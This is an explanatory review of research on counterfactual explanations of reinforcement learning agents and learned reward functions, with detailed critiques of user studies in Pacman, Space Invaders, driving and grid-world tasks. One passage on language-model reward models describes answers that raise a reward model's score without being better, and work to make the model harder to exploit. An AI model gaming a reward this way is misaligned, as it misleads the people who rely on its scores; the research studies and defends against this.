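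The method doesn't need the original reward function, so it can be used on agents of unknown origin, but this limits what it can explain. If a customer asked the delivery robot never to cross mud, the program could produce the four-step detour in the second scene, but it could not show that the robot didn't take this route because it is worse by one point. The method also relies on the original policy to complete the task once the agent has left its usual route. Lequen and colleagues therefore require a full policy instead of a single recorded path, and they expect the agent to recover if that policy works well in most of the states it can reach. The Amidar agent tested by Witty and colleagues would not meet that condition, because it mostly stood still after small changes to its game.

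## How can pairs of trajectories reveal what a learned reward function rewards?

The delivery robot's designers chose its reward weights, so they could tell the customer what those weights are. For many tasks nobody can write down a good reward function, and a program learns one from data instead. The data may be demonstrations, as in inverse reinforcement learning, or people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. The result is often a neural network that takes in a state and an action and returns a number. The learned function may be wrong, because many reward functions fit the same demonstrations and the demonstrator may have made mistakes. People can't tell this from the numbers alone, since a reward of 4 for a stretch of driving could reflect the car's speed, its position in the lane or an accident of training.

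People use reward learning because they can't write down the true reward function, so they can't check a learned function by comparing it with the true one. They can instead train an agent on the learned function and watch what it does. But Wehner (2023) points out in *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* that bad behaviour may then come from the agent's training rather than from the reward function.

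Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, instead keep the reward function fixed and compare how it scores different behaviour. Each explanation consists of two partial trajectories that start in the same state, one real and one hypothetical, and the average reward per step for each. In their example, a car drives straight on and gets 4, while in the hypothetical trajectory it swerves towards the other lane and gets 2. A viewer might conclude that the function penalises swerving, or that it penalises being near the other lane. This pair is consistent with both conclusions, but a pair in which the car swerves away from that lane could distinguish them.

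They alter whole trajectories rather than single states because some altered states might be impossible to reach, and a single state can't show how the function scores a plan that takes several steps. They show only one hypothetical trajectory for each real one, so that the viewer sees a wider range of situations.

### Six criteria for a good pair

From the research on counterfactual explanations, Wehner and colleagues collected nine criteria. Their method meets three of them automatically, and they turned the other six into scores:

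| Criterion | What it measures | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Absolute difference between the two average rewards | High |
| Proximity | Distance between the two trajectories | Low |
| Diversity | Difference from earlier pairs in length, starting time and whether the hypothetical trajectory earns more or less | High |
| State importance | How strongly the policy favours one action in the starting state | High |
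| Realism | Average reward of the hypothetical trajectory minus that of the real one | High |
| Sparsity | Combined length of the two trajectories | Low |

Validity is therefore the size of a difference here, not the share of counterfactuals that work, and sparsity counts steps instead of changed features.

To compute proximity, the program matches each step of one trajectory with the most similar step of the other and averages the distances. It repeats this in the other direction and takes the larger result. In Wehner and colleagues' test environment, where an agent rescues people from a fire, the distance between two steps is 1.5 for each square between the agent's positions, plus 0.5 if the actions differ, plus the number of changes needed to make the people's positions match. They chose these factors by checking whether the result agreed with their own sense of similarity.

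Realism is meant to favour trajectories that an agent trained on the reward function would be likely to produce, on the assumption that such an agent earns high rewards. A hypothetical trajectory that earns more than the real one does well on both realism and validity. When it earns less, the two criteria conflict, because the lower reward improves its validity but reduces its realism. The swerving car earns less, but such trajectories are probably more useful to someone who wants to know what the function penalises.

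The formula for state importance has a more basic problem. The text says that the program maximises negative entropy, which is highest when the policy strongly favours one action. The printed formula is ordinary entropy:

$$-\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s_0)\,\log \pi(a \mid s_0)$$

This quantity is 0.69 when the policy chooses evenly between two actions and 0.06 when it chooses one of them 99% of the time. Maximising it would select the states in which the policy is least certain, which are the opposite of critical states.

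The program rescales each score to between 0 and 1, with 1 as the best, and adds them up:

$$\rho = \sum_{c} \omega_c\, \frac{q_c - \min_c}{\max_c - \min_c}$$

q_c is the score on criterion c, ω_c is its weight, and the minimum and maximum are the most extreme values seen in trial runs. Equal weights do not give the criteria equal influence. A few very long trajectories stretch the scale for sparsity, for instance, so nearly all pairs score close to 1 on it. In one test with random weights, the chosen pair ranked above 80% of the candidates on validity, on average, but above only 37% on diversity.

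Wehner and colleagues suggest adapting the weights to the viewer. The program draws several sets of weights at random, generates explanations with each, tests how much the viewer learns from them and keeps the best set. They did this with neural networks as viewers, which can start afresh for every set of weights. A person would remember the earlier explanations, so later ones would appear to teach more than they do. Researchers could test each set on a different group of people, but the chosen weights would then suit an average viewer instead of a particular one.

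### Two ways to find a pair

The first algorithm is a Monte Carlo tree search, like the one in RACCER, except that each node is a partial trajectory and the search maximises ρ. It treats every state of the real trajectory as a possible starting point. It scores a new branch by continuing with random actions, with a 35% chance of stopping at each step, and then computing ρ for the resulting trajectory and a segment of the real one of the same length. After ten rounds, it commits to the action with the highest value and searches again from the next state, until it chooses to stop or the episode ends.

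The program then keeps the pair with the highest ρ across all starting points. It ignores actions that the policy gives a probability of 0.3% or less. In the test environment the agent has up to nine actions, and stopping is a tenth option, so ten rounds may do little more than try each option once. But more rounds helped only slightly, while more starting points clearly helped.

The second algorithm, Deviate and Continue, is simpler. At each possible starting point, it samples actions from the policy until one leads to a different state from the real trajectory. It does this for three steps in a row, then follows the policy without requiring a different state, with a 55% chance of stopping at each step. The program again keeps the best pair. COViz produces its alternatives in much the same way but forces one action instead of three.

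The point at which a trajectory stops can change what a reader concludes about the reward function. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for rescuing a person and 1 point for each step spent at a fire extinguisher. In the actual trajectory, it stays at the extinguisher for four steps and averages 1 point per step. In the hypothetical one, it walks for three steps and rescues someone on the fourth, averaging 2.5. If both trajectories stop one step earlier, the averages are 1 and 0, and leaving the extinguisher looks like a mistake. The rewards shown are still correct, but the shorter version leaves out the rescue. This matters in practice because the trajectories from the tree search averaged only 2.8 steps in one test, and those from Deviate and Continue averaged 5.

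### The burning building

Those are the true rewards in Wehner and colleagues' environment, a six-by-six grid that represents a burning building. It contains seven people to rescue, a fire extinguisher in one corner, and obstacles. The agent, the people and the obstacles start in random places, and each episode lasts 75 steps.

Wehner and colleagues first trained an agent on the true rewards and recorded 1,000 of its episodes as demonstrations. They then used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains two networks against each other. One learns a reward function that scores the demonstrations higher than the other network's behaviour, and the other learns a policy whose behaviour is hard to tell from the demonstrations. They wanted to explain this learned reward function. They ran the learned policy for another 1,000 episodes, and each algorithm generated one explanation per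 episode. As a baseline, a third program started at a random point and took random actions, with a 15% chance of stopping at each step.

Instead of people, a proxy learner studied the explanations. It was a neural network with four layers, and it received 46 features of each trajectory, such as the number of people rescued, the steps spent at the extinguisher and the average distance to the nearest person. From 800 explanations it learned to predict the average reward of each trajectory and also the difference between the two:

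$$L_{\text{single}} = \big(M(t_{o}) - \bar R(t_{o})\big)^2 + \big(M(t_{c}) - \bar R(t_{c})\big)^2$$

$$L_{\text{contrast}} = \Big[\big(M(t_{o}) - M(t_{c})\big) - \big(\bar R(t_{o}) - \bar R(t_{c})\big)\Big]^2$$

M is the learner's prediction, R̄ is the average reward under the learned function, t_o is the real trajectory and t_c is the hypothetical one. If the rewards are 4 and 2 and the learner predicts 5 and 3, it gets the difference right even though both predictions are wrong. Wehner and colleagues included the second task because people learn from counterfactuals by comparing them with what happened.

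They measured success by the correlation between the learner's predictions and the learned function's rewards on new pairs. Adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change the correlation. That is appropriate here because every episode has the same length, so the constant wouldn't change the best policy either. It would change the best policy for the delivery robot, whose episode ends on arrival. Adding 2 to the reward for every step would turn the robot's penalty of 1 into a gain of 1, and it would do best never to arrive.

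### What the proxy learned

On new pairs from the algorithm that had supplied its training pairs, the learner's predictions were almost perfect, with correlations of around 0.95 for all three programs. Wehner and colleagues also tested it on 600 pairs, 200 from each program. The thesis gives the exact correlations:

| Source of the training pairs | Predicting the difference | Predicting each reward |
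|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Deviate and Continue | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Random | 0.15 | 0.31 |

A correlation of 0.60 means that the predictions account for 36% of the variation in the rewards. The learner had learned something general about the reward function, but it missed most of what makes one trajectory's reward differ from another's. The correlation probably overstates how well it predicts rewards for unfamiliar behaviour, because a third of the test pairs came from the same program as its training pairs.

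The random baseline was at a disadvantage in this test. Two thirds of the test pairs came from the two algorithms that optimise the six criteria, and both tend to choose short trajectories from early in the episode, when more people still need rescuing. In a separate comparison, their pairs began at about step 21 on average, compared with about step 43 for random pairs. Both algorithms also used the best of 30 sets of weights. A neutral test set, such as trajectories drawn evenly from whole episodes, would show how much of the gap remains. The comparison also does not show that pairs are more informative than single trajectories, because the baseline consisted of pairs too.

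The methods that gave better results were slower. To produce 1,000 explanations, the tree search takes about four hours, at 15 seconds each, Deviate and Continue takes an hour and a half, and the random program takes 40 seconds.

Wehner and colleagues offer several reasons why the correlations were not higher, including too few examples and information lost in the 46 features. They also describe the learned reward function as noisy, since it often gives different rewards in situations that look alike. This noise is a problem for the method itself, because an algorithm that looks for the largest difference in reward will tend to find the places where the function is most erratic. A viewer will then look for a reason in the agent's behaviour where there is none.

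The experiment also doesn't test whether the explanations expose errors in the learned reward function, which is their purpose. A high correlation shows that the learner can imitate the learned function, whether or not that function is right. Wehner and colleagues knew the true rewards, so they could have tested whether the explanations reveal where the learned function differs from them.

### Which criteria mattered

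To find out what makes a pair informative, the researchers generated 1,000 explanations with each of 30 random sets of weights, then trained ten learners on each set of explanations. The weight on validity correlated most strongly with what the learners gained. The weights on realism, proximity, diversity and state importance correlated moderately, and the weight on sparsity had almost no correlation or a negative one. With only 30 sets, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be significant at the usual level, so the order of the middle four is uncertain.

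The best set of weights for predicting differences with the tree search gave high weights to validity (0.98), proximity (0.98) and sparsity (0.85). In the workshop version, Wehner and colleagues suggest that the high weight for sparsity may be a fluke. They also report there that the same weights were best for both algorithms, but the appendix to the longer version shows that this was true only for predicting single rewards.

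State importance had a weight above 0.9 in three of the four worst sets listed there. If the program followed the printed formula, it chose states in which the agent was undecided, so this result is not evidence against showing critical states.

### From a network to a person

Wehner and colleagues state that their experiments do not show whether people learn anything from the pairs. When they replaced the neural network with a linear model, which can only add up weighted features, the correlations fell to between 0.1 and 0.4. The model now learned more from pairs generated by Deviate and Continue than from those generated by the tree search, and realism became the most important criterion for the tree search's pairs. Since the better algorithm seems to depend on which model does the learning, it remains unclear which would work better for people.

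A person would also have to learn from far fewer pairs than the network. At 30 seconds each, 800 pairs would take nearly seven hours, so about ten is more realistic. The experiment has no results for so few. Training the network on ten pairs and then a hundred would have been an easy way to see how fast it learned, but it would still reveal little about people, because they bring expectations to the task. Someone who sees a burning building will guess at once that rescuing people earns points. That guess makes hundreds of examples unnecessary if the learned function does reward rescues, but it may hide the error if the function doesn't.

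The network's 46 input features also made its task easier, because they included the number of people rescued and the steps spent at the extinguisher, which together determine the true reward. A person watching a moving picture has to notice what changed before judging whether it matters. Wehner and colleagues expect sparsity to matter more for people, because a person can weigh only a few features at once, while a network can weigh dozens.

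Diversity should also matter more in a small set. The program compares each new pair with the most similar ones already shown. After several hundred pairs, there is nearly always a close match, so the diversity criterion hardly affects the choice. Among the first ten pairs, it could determine which situations the viewer sees.

Research on classifiers gives another reason for caution about computed scores. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found in a pilot study that common measures fitted users' preferences poorly. A model that learned separate feature weights for each user predicted with 84% accuracy which explanation that user would prefer, and it matched users' preferences 34% better than measures such as proximity. This supports calibrating to the viewer, although the explanation that people prefer may not be the one that teaches them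 most.

### Language models and robots

Much of the recent work concerns reward models for language models, which are networks that learn from human preferences to score written answers. There is no simulator to search, so a program rewrites the text. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from two answers to the same question, one of which scores higher. A language model proposes specific behaviours that might explain the gap. The program adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

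This goes further than the pair with the swerving car, where the viewer has to think of possible reasons and can't test them. He and colleagues also use the results to train the explainer, by rewarding explanations that passed the checks more than ones that failed. Across three reward models, the trained explainers passed both checks 38% to 48% of the time, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model. More than half of the trained explainers' explanations still failed at least one check, though readers may have found them just as plausible as the ones that passed.

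He and colleagues then look for behaviours that raise the score without improving the answer. They add such a behaviour to answers that people had rejected and train the reward model to keep scoring the altered answers below the preferred ones. They report that this made the reward model harder to exploit and largely preserved its general ability to judge answers. Wehner had proposed a similar cycle for agents, in which a person sees an explanation, notices an error and gives new demonstrations to correct it.

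*Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses real pairs of answers to explain reward models made up of several specialised parts, called experts. For each expert, it selects the pairs in which the expert's contribution differs most between the preferred and the rejected answer. Earlier work described each expert by the questions it receives, which doesn't show how it judges the answers. The selection rule is close to Wehner and colleagues' validity, the criterion that mattered most for the neural network.

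Tests with people have mostly addressed other questions. Wehner and colleagues cite experiments by Sanneman and Shah on how well people understand explanations of reward functions, but these covered only linear functions, like the delivery robot's. In robotics, people have compared hypothetical trajectories to teach a reward function. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) describes a program that keeps several estimates of the reward weights and predicts what the robot would do if each were correct. People choose the resulting trajectory they prefer, and the program revises its estimates.

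A later version, *CRED* (2026), includes a user study with real robot tasks. In a tabletop task, the reward functions learned from participants' choices had a median correlation of 0.97 with the intended ones, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other ways of choosing the trajectories. People can evidently judge such pairs well enough to convey a goal. But the instructions told them which goal to convey, so the study doesn't show whether they could have worked out an unknown reward function from the same trajectories.

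## Do counterfactuals help people find faulty agents and recognise an agent's goal?

Wehner and colleagues tested their explanations on a neural network. Several groups of researchers have tested what people learn from counterfactuals by giving participants a task that depends on understanding an agent, such as identifying which of two agents is faulty or naming an agent's goal, and counting the correct answers.

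Olson and colleagues first checked whether their generated Space Invaders frames looked real. Thirty people with no expertise in machine learning played the game for five minutes and then rated 30 frames on a scale from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Ten frames came from the game, ten from the full method, and ten from a stripped-down generator without the encoder, the discriminator or the Wasserstein autoencoder. The average ratings were 4.97 for the real frames, 4.00 for the full method and 1.93 for the stripped-down generator.

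Olson and colleagues report no significant difference between frames generated by the full method and real frames (p = 0.458). This p-value is surprisingly high for a gap of almost a whole point, and a non-significant result doesn't show that there is no difference. The average rating corresponds to the label "more than half real" for the generated frames and "most parts real" for the real ones.

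### An agent that can't see its own ship

For their main study, Olson and colleagues needed a fault that people couldn't spot just by watching the agent play. Several candidates were too obvious. For example, an agent that couldn't see half the screen played only in the other half, and an agent that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. They chose an agent that couldn't see the ship it controls, which needed 160 million steps of training to score about as well as the normal agent.

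Sixty people, in two groups of 30, played the game, watched a video of each agent, and said which agent had a malfunction and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. After a tutorial, they studied 20 scenes, ten for each agent. Each screen showed the original frame, a changed frame in which the agent would act differently, and a copy of the original with the changes highlighted. One group saw generated frames, and the other saw the most similar real frames in which the agent had taken a different action. For each scene, participants ticked the objects they thought the agent paid attention to. At the end, they saw a chart of their total ticks for each agent and answered the original questions again.

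| Answer | Generated frames, before | Generated frames, after | Real frames, before | Real frames, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the faulty agent | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Picked the normal agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Couldn't tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Also named the ship | 0 | 18 | 0 | 5 |

Among participants shown generated frames, correct answers rose from 57% to 90%, and 60% named the ship as the agent's blind spot. Among those shown real frames, correct answers fell from 63% to 47%, and 17% named the ship. The generator never moved the ship in the faulty agent's frames, so someone who looked through ten of them could notice that other objects changed but the ship didn't. The real frames came from other moments of play, when the ship was often somewhere else, which hid the fault.

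The second group's results are weak evidence for Olson and colleagues' conclusion that giving people no explanation is better than giving them a bad one. The number who picked the wrong agent stayed at nine, and the main change was that more people couldn't tell. Even if five people switched away from the correct answer and nobody switched to it, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.06.

Olson and colleagues say that people could not identify the faulty agent by watching only the videos, but 36 of the 55 who picked an agent picked correctly, which is better than guessing would usually produce. However, nobody named the ship, which was the correct diagnosis, though random guessing would have produced seven or eight correct answers. People seem to have noticed that something was odd but blamed the wrong object. One participant suspected the barriers because they had more damage on the side facing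 the ship. The generated frames were therefore most useful for correcting the diagnosis.

### How much of the gain came from the pictures?

Everyone answered the questions a second time after a tutorial and at least ten more minutes of studying the agents, and by then they knew what to look for. Comparing their answers before and after therefore can't separate the effect of the pictures from that of the extra study. The group shown real frames helps separate them, because it had the same tutorial, number of scenes and kind of chart but did not improve. The most convincing comparison is between the two groups at the end, when 27 of 30 people in the counterfactual group picked the faulty agent, against 14 of 30 in the real-frame group. A chi-square test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.0003.

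Besides the source of the frames, the groups differed in how the program chose the alternative action. For the generated frames, it chose the action that required the largest change to the agent's internal state, since smaller changes were often invisible. For the real frames, it chose the action with the closest match, since more distant matches looked nothing like the original. Both choices are reasonable, but the study therefore compares two complete methods and can't show how much of the difference is due to generating the frames.

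Participants in both groups found the chart helpful, and one said it influenced their decision most. Ticking boxes for the same four objects twenty times also prompts people to check whether the ship ever changes. Someone who looked at the pictures without the chart and checkboxes might not notice.

The most serious problem is that Olson and colleagues tuned the generator to make larger changes for the faulty agent. When everything else changes more, a motionless ship stands out. A tester who doesn't know which of two agents is faulty can't tune the generator this way, so the 90% may be too optimistic for real testing.

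The published p-values can't be used to judge the result. For the rise from 17 to 27 correct answers, the paper gives 0.0011 in one place and 10⁻⁹ in another. For the real frames, it first reports a significant improvement (p = 0.0009) and later a non-significant fall (p = 0.1432), and the counts show a fall. The chi-square test is also the wrong one for comparing the same people's answers before and after. A suitable test depends on how many people switched from right to wrong. In the group with generated frames, the counts show that at most three people did, so the p-value would be between 0.002 and 0.02. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be chance, though this doesn't show what caused it.

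### Faults outside the agent

An agent can fail because its environment has changed. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* describes a study in which 70 people had to work out why a simulated robot had failed to make coffee. The recipes used ingredients such as lava so that participants could not guess the answer from common sense. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. Participants watched a video, looked at four snapshots from it, and chose which object was responsible and what had happened to it. A random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

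Thirty-seven participants saw each snapshot alongside a generated image of what the robot would have needed to see to act correctly. They identified the causes of failure more accurately than the 33 who saw only the snapshots. But the robot had trained only in the unaltered environment, and the researchers had deliberately let it overfit, meaning that it learned that environment too closely to cope with changes. The generated images therefore look much like the original environment, and participants could find the cause by spotting the difference. A snapshot from a successful run, which the control group didn't get, might have helped just as much.

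*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people investigate an agent by asking their own questions. For example, a user can ask for clips in which a car starts in lane 1 and finishes in lane 4, and the program searches recorded runs for matches. People with some knowledge of AI did better on a debugging task with this tool than with a fixed summary of the agent's behaviour, and they formed and tested hypotheses about the agent. The clips show real behaviour, so this is not evidence about counterfactuals. But it suggests a limitation of Olson and colleagues' study, in which the program chose both the scene and the alternative action, so participants could not ask their own "why not?" questions.

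### Why a goal is harder to recognise than a blind spot

A viewer only had to notice which object never changed in the pictures to find the agent that couldn't see its ship. This can work even when most of the pictures are invalid.

An agent's goal shows in how objects change in its counterfactual pictures and how the agent responds. Huber and colleagues trained three Pacman agents, one to pursue blue ghosts, one to pursue power pills and one to survive. Ordinary ghosts matter to all three, because a dead Pacman can't collect anything, so ghosts may change in every agent's pictures. The viewer has to work out whether Pacman is avoiding a ghost, chasing it or passing it on the way to something else. An invalid picture can suggest the wrong answer, and noticing that ghosts change won't correct it.

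Huber and colleagues used these three agents in a preregistered study. They recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and assigned 30 to each of three groups. Everyone saw five scenes for each agent, chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, together with the action the agent took. One group saw nothing else. In the other two groups, a slider under each scene gradually turned it into a counterfactual state. Olson and colleagues' method generated these states for one group, and GANterfactual-RL generated them for the other.

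Participants then chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to the agent's strategy, from a list of six: Pacman, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. They earned a point if they chose only the correct object, with or without Pacman. The maximum was three points, one for each agent. Someone who picked one of the other five objects at random for each agent would average 0.6 points.

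| Group | People after exclusions | Mean score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals | 30 | 0.80 |
| Olson and colleagues' method | 28 | 1.18 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

People who saw only the scenes and actions did little better than guessing. With GANterfactual-RL, the mean score doubled, which is notable because the pictures were often wrong. If the validity that Huber and colleagues measured on test frames also held for the study's scenes, only two or three of the five pictures for each agent were correct with GANterfactual-RL, and about one of the five with the older method.

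The exclusions were uneven across groups. Huber and colleagues removed participants who had not looked at any of the counterfactuals, who gave nonsensical answers or who finished much too quickly. Only people in the two counterfactual groups could be excluded for the first reason. This may have removed inattentive people from those groups while similar people stayed in the control group, where nobody was excluded. But it can't explain the whole difference, because the GANterfactual-RL group's mean would still have been 1.27 if all seven people removed from it had scored zero.

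Huber and colleagues compare their result with two similar studies of other explanations, in which people reached 37% of the maximum score with saliency maps and 60% with charts that split the agent's expected reward by type. They report their own figure as 50%, though 1.65 out of 3 is 55%. The charts require an agent designed for the purpose, whereas GANterfactual-RL works on already trained agents.

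### What the one-tailed tests show

Huber and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which can only detect a difference in the direction they predicted. A p-value near 0 supports the prediction, while one near 1 means that the data point the other way but doesn't establish a difference in that direction.

They predicted that people would understand the agents better with GANterfactual-RL than without counterfactuals, and the test strongly supports this (p = 0.001). They also predicted that it would do better than the older method, but the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.038). A strict correction for the three comparisons in this task would require a p-value below 0.017, so the second result would no longer be significant.

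Huber and colleagues' third prediction was that the older method's pictures would mislead people and lower their scores. The scores were higher instead, and the one-tailed test for lower scores gave a p-value of 0.953. Huber and colleagues say that even these pictures led to a better understanding than no pictures, but the test doesn't show that. A two-tailed test, which looks for a difference in either direction, would have given a p-value of about 0.09. The safer conclusion is that the older pictures did not do the expected harm.

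### Choosing the right agent for a job

Knowing an agent's goal should help people decide when to use it. Huber and colleagues therefore showed the same participants each pair of agents and asked which they would choose to score the most points and which to survive the longest. The participants could again see the scenes, the explanations and their own earlier descriptions of the agents. Neither kind of counterfactual improved their choices. The p-value for an advantage of GANterfactual-RL over no counterfactuals was 0.852, so if anything, participants who saw its counterfactuals did slightly worse than those who saw none.

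The agents' real performance suggests a reason:

| Agent | Average points | Average steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| Blue ghosts | 2,036 | 708 |
| Power pills | 1,488 | 696 |
| Survival | 944 | 6,490 |

Participants answered five scored questions, three about points and two about survival, because two of the agents had survival times too close to compare. The survival agent lasted about nine times as long as the other agents but scored the fewest points. Huber and colleagues note that people often assume an agent that survives longer will collect more points. Someone who held this belief but recognised every agent's goal perfectly would answer both survival questions correctly and wrongly choose the survival agent in two of the three points questions. They would get three of the five questions right, compared with two and a half on average from guessing.

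So the task tested knowledge of Pacman at least as much as knowledge of the agents, and a counterfactual state contains no information about scores. The study was also small. Huber and colleagues planned it to detect differences of about 0.7 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### Watching what the other action leads to

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* notes that researchers have applied counterfactual explanations of agents only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. Amitai and colleagues tested COViz on a simulated motorway, which is a partial exception, although it too is a simple game in which a green rectangle moves among blue ones. COViz shows a video of what follows the agent's action alongside one of what would have followed its second-best action.

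They trained three agents to give different weights to changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. For each agent, participants watched four scenes and then judged which of two kinds of behaviour the agent gave more weight to. Some saw COViz, some saw a chart that split the expected reward by type, and some saw both. A control group saw only the scenes. After exclusions, 115 people took part in the first study, each with one kind of explanation. In the second study, 49 people tried all three.

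| What participants saw | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward chart | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward chart | 64% | 63% |

The combination was clearly better than either explanation alone. In the second study, participants always saw it last, so practice may have helped, but the first study didn't have this problem and gave almost the same figure. Each explanation provides information the other lacks. A long bar in the chart could mean that the agent values fast driving highly, or just that it expects many chances to drive fast from that point. The video shows what the car does, but not which part of that behaviour earned the reward. The combination helped most with an agent whose two strongest preferences, for the right-hand lane and for changing lanes, are hard to tell apart by watching.

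The evidence for COViz alone is much weaker. Amitai and colleagues describe it as beneficial by itself, but they report no test of its 42% against the 31% for scenes only. They also say that people did better than chance with either explanation alone. Guessing between two kinds of behaviour would give 50%, and all four averages are below that. The claim would make sense if participants could also choose a third answer, such as "no preference", but the task description includes no such option.

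The choice of scenes also affected the results. When Amitai and colleagues repeated the study with scenes drawn at random from the agents' runs, each explanation helped in the informative scenes, but only the combination did better than chance in the less informative ones.

### Recognising a goal from a single moment

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to identify the goal of a Ms. Pacman agent. None of the four types of explanation they compared was counterfactual, but the results help to show what information reveals a goal. Each question showed one moment of play with an explanation, and the possible goals were to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive or to lose a life as quickly as possible. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

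| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did from a similar moment | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The video was the only explanation that worked for all the goals. The reward forecast did better than chance mainly because losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. People evidently expected different parts of the screen to matter for each goal than the ones the network used.

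People therefore learn little about an agent's goal from an explanation of its next action alone, which is consistent with Huber and colleagues' control group scoring close to chance. A counterfactual state also explains only the next action, but Huber and colleagues' participants could compare five of them for each agent. Towers and colleagues' participants had to judge from a single moment. A counterfactual trajectory is more like the successful video because it shows behaviour over time, though the modest scores for COViz suggest that showing more behaviour is not always enough.

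### People's ratings and their answers

People can't always tell which explanations helped them, so researchers can't rely on asking. All 60 participants in Olson and colleagues' study said they found the explanations useful. This included the group shown real frames, in which fewer people picked the faulty agent after seeing the explanations than before.

In an earlier version of the study, participants rated their own understanding of the agent before and after seeing ten counterfactual states. Of the 30 participants, 15 gave a higher rating afterwards, 8 gave a lower one and 7 gave the same rating. Olson and colleagues took this as a sign that the pictures helped, although the result was not significant (p = 0.098). They acknowledged that an objective measure would be better, and the later study provided one by using a faulty agent.

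In Huber and colleagues' study, satisfaction ratings and correct answers moved in opposite directions. In the understanding task, average satisfaction was 3.77 out of 5 for people without counterfactuals and 3.20 for those who saw the older method's counterfactuals (p = 0.004). In the agent-choice task, the ratings were 3.75 and 3.14. GANterfactual-RL did not raise satisfaction either. In the understanding task, the one-tailed test for an increase gave a p-value of 0.996. A two-tailed test would have given about 0.008, so the group that understood the agents best was probably less satisfied than the group that understood them least. Huber and colleagues did not plan a test for this difference.

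They suggest that visual flaws in the pictures and the effort of interpreting them may be to blame. Some participants in both counterfactual groups complained about flaws, but flaws can't be the whole explanation, because Amitai and colleagues found a similar pattern with videos that came straight from the simulator. Satisfaction in their first study did not differ significantly between groups, and the highest average, 5.4 out of 7, came from the people who saw no explanation. In the second study, 57% of participants ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last of the three, although participants gave the most correct answers with the combination. One participant called it too confusing.

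Confidence is also an unreliable guide to accuracy. In Towers and colleagues' study, people who felt very confident after reading a sentence about the next action were right 21% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They also rated their understanding of these sentences almost as highly as their understanding of the videos, even though they gave nearly twice as many correct answers with the videos. Confident answers tended to be more accurate only with the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% among the unconfident to 60% among the very confident.

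The coffee study is the exception, because people who saw the generated images found more causes and also reported higher satisfaction and trust and less mental effort. The images nearly showed the answer, which may be why people liked them. The increase in trust is less welcome, because the agent had failed in all four scenarios.

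## Do counterfactuals help people predict what an agent will do?

Predicting an agent's next move is harder than naming its goal or blind spot, because the person also has to apply that knowledge to a new situation. According to Lee and colleagues, people first work out from a robot's behaviour which rewards it pursues, and then plan as the robot would with those rewards. A mistake in either step can lead to a wrong prediction. The second step can be hard even for someone who knows the exact reward weights, especially when there are many of them. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Sukkerd and colleagues which suggests that people understand a robot's policy better if they see demonstrations as well as the numbers.

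A person's score also depends on which situations the test includes. Suppose the delivery robot detours around one patch of mud but drives straight through two. Someone who has noticed only that the robot avoids mud will predict a detour in both cases, while someone who thinks it always takes the shortest route will predict a straight path in both. Each person scores 50%, although neither knows how the robot weighs mud against steps. A high score is therefore evidence of understanding only if mistaken beliefs would have led to wrong answers.

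In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), which Frost and colleagues cite, Anderson and colleagues tested saliency maps and explanations of reward on people. They concluded that no single explanation suits every situation and that people understand an agent best when they have several kinds.

### Worse than guessing

Frost and colleagues tested whether people could predict when an agent would fail. Their agent had learned to reach a goal in a grid of four connected rooms, always starting in the top-left room. It usually failed when it started in another room.

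Thirty Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, in three groups of ten, each watched ten videos of the agent. The first group saw random runs from the usual starting room. The second saw runs that started in the same room and contained critical states, which in this study were the ten states where the policy was most certain of its action. The third saw counterfactual trajectories, in which the agent took over from a random square in any of the four rooms.

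Everyone then answered ten questions. In each, they saw the agent in a room where it had not trained, then picked which of three possible continuations they thought was real. Frost and colleagues produced the two wrong continuations with policies they wrote by hand. One always reached the goal, and the other failed in a way that looked different from the agent's failure.

People who had watched counterfactual trajectories picked the right continuation 36.4% of the time, compared with 14.6% for those who had watched critical states and 4% for those who had watched random runs. The counterfactual group did significantly better than the other two, but hardly better than the 33.3% expected from guessing.

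People guessing at random would have scored far more than 4%, so a score that low suggests a mistaken belief about the agent. The random runs showed the agent doing well from its usual room, and one of the wrong answers showed it doing equally well from the new room. Someone who expected it to succeed everywhere would choose that answer every time and score zero. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants did assume an agent that does well in one situation will do well in others. Some also assumed that an agent always acts the same way in the same situation.

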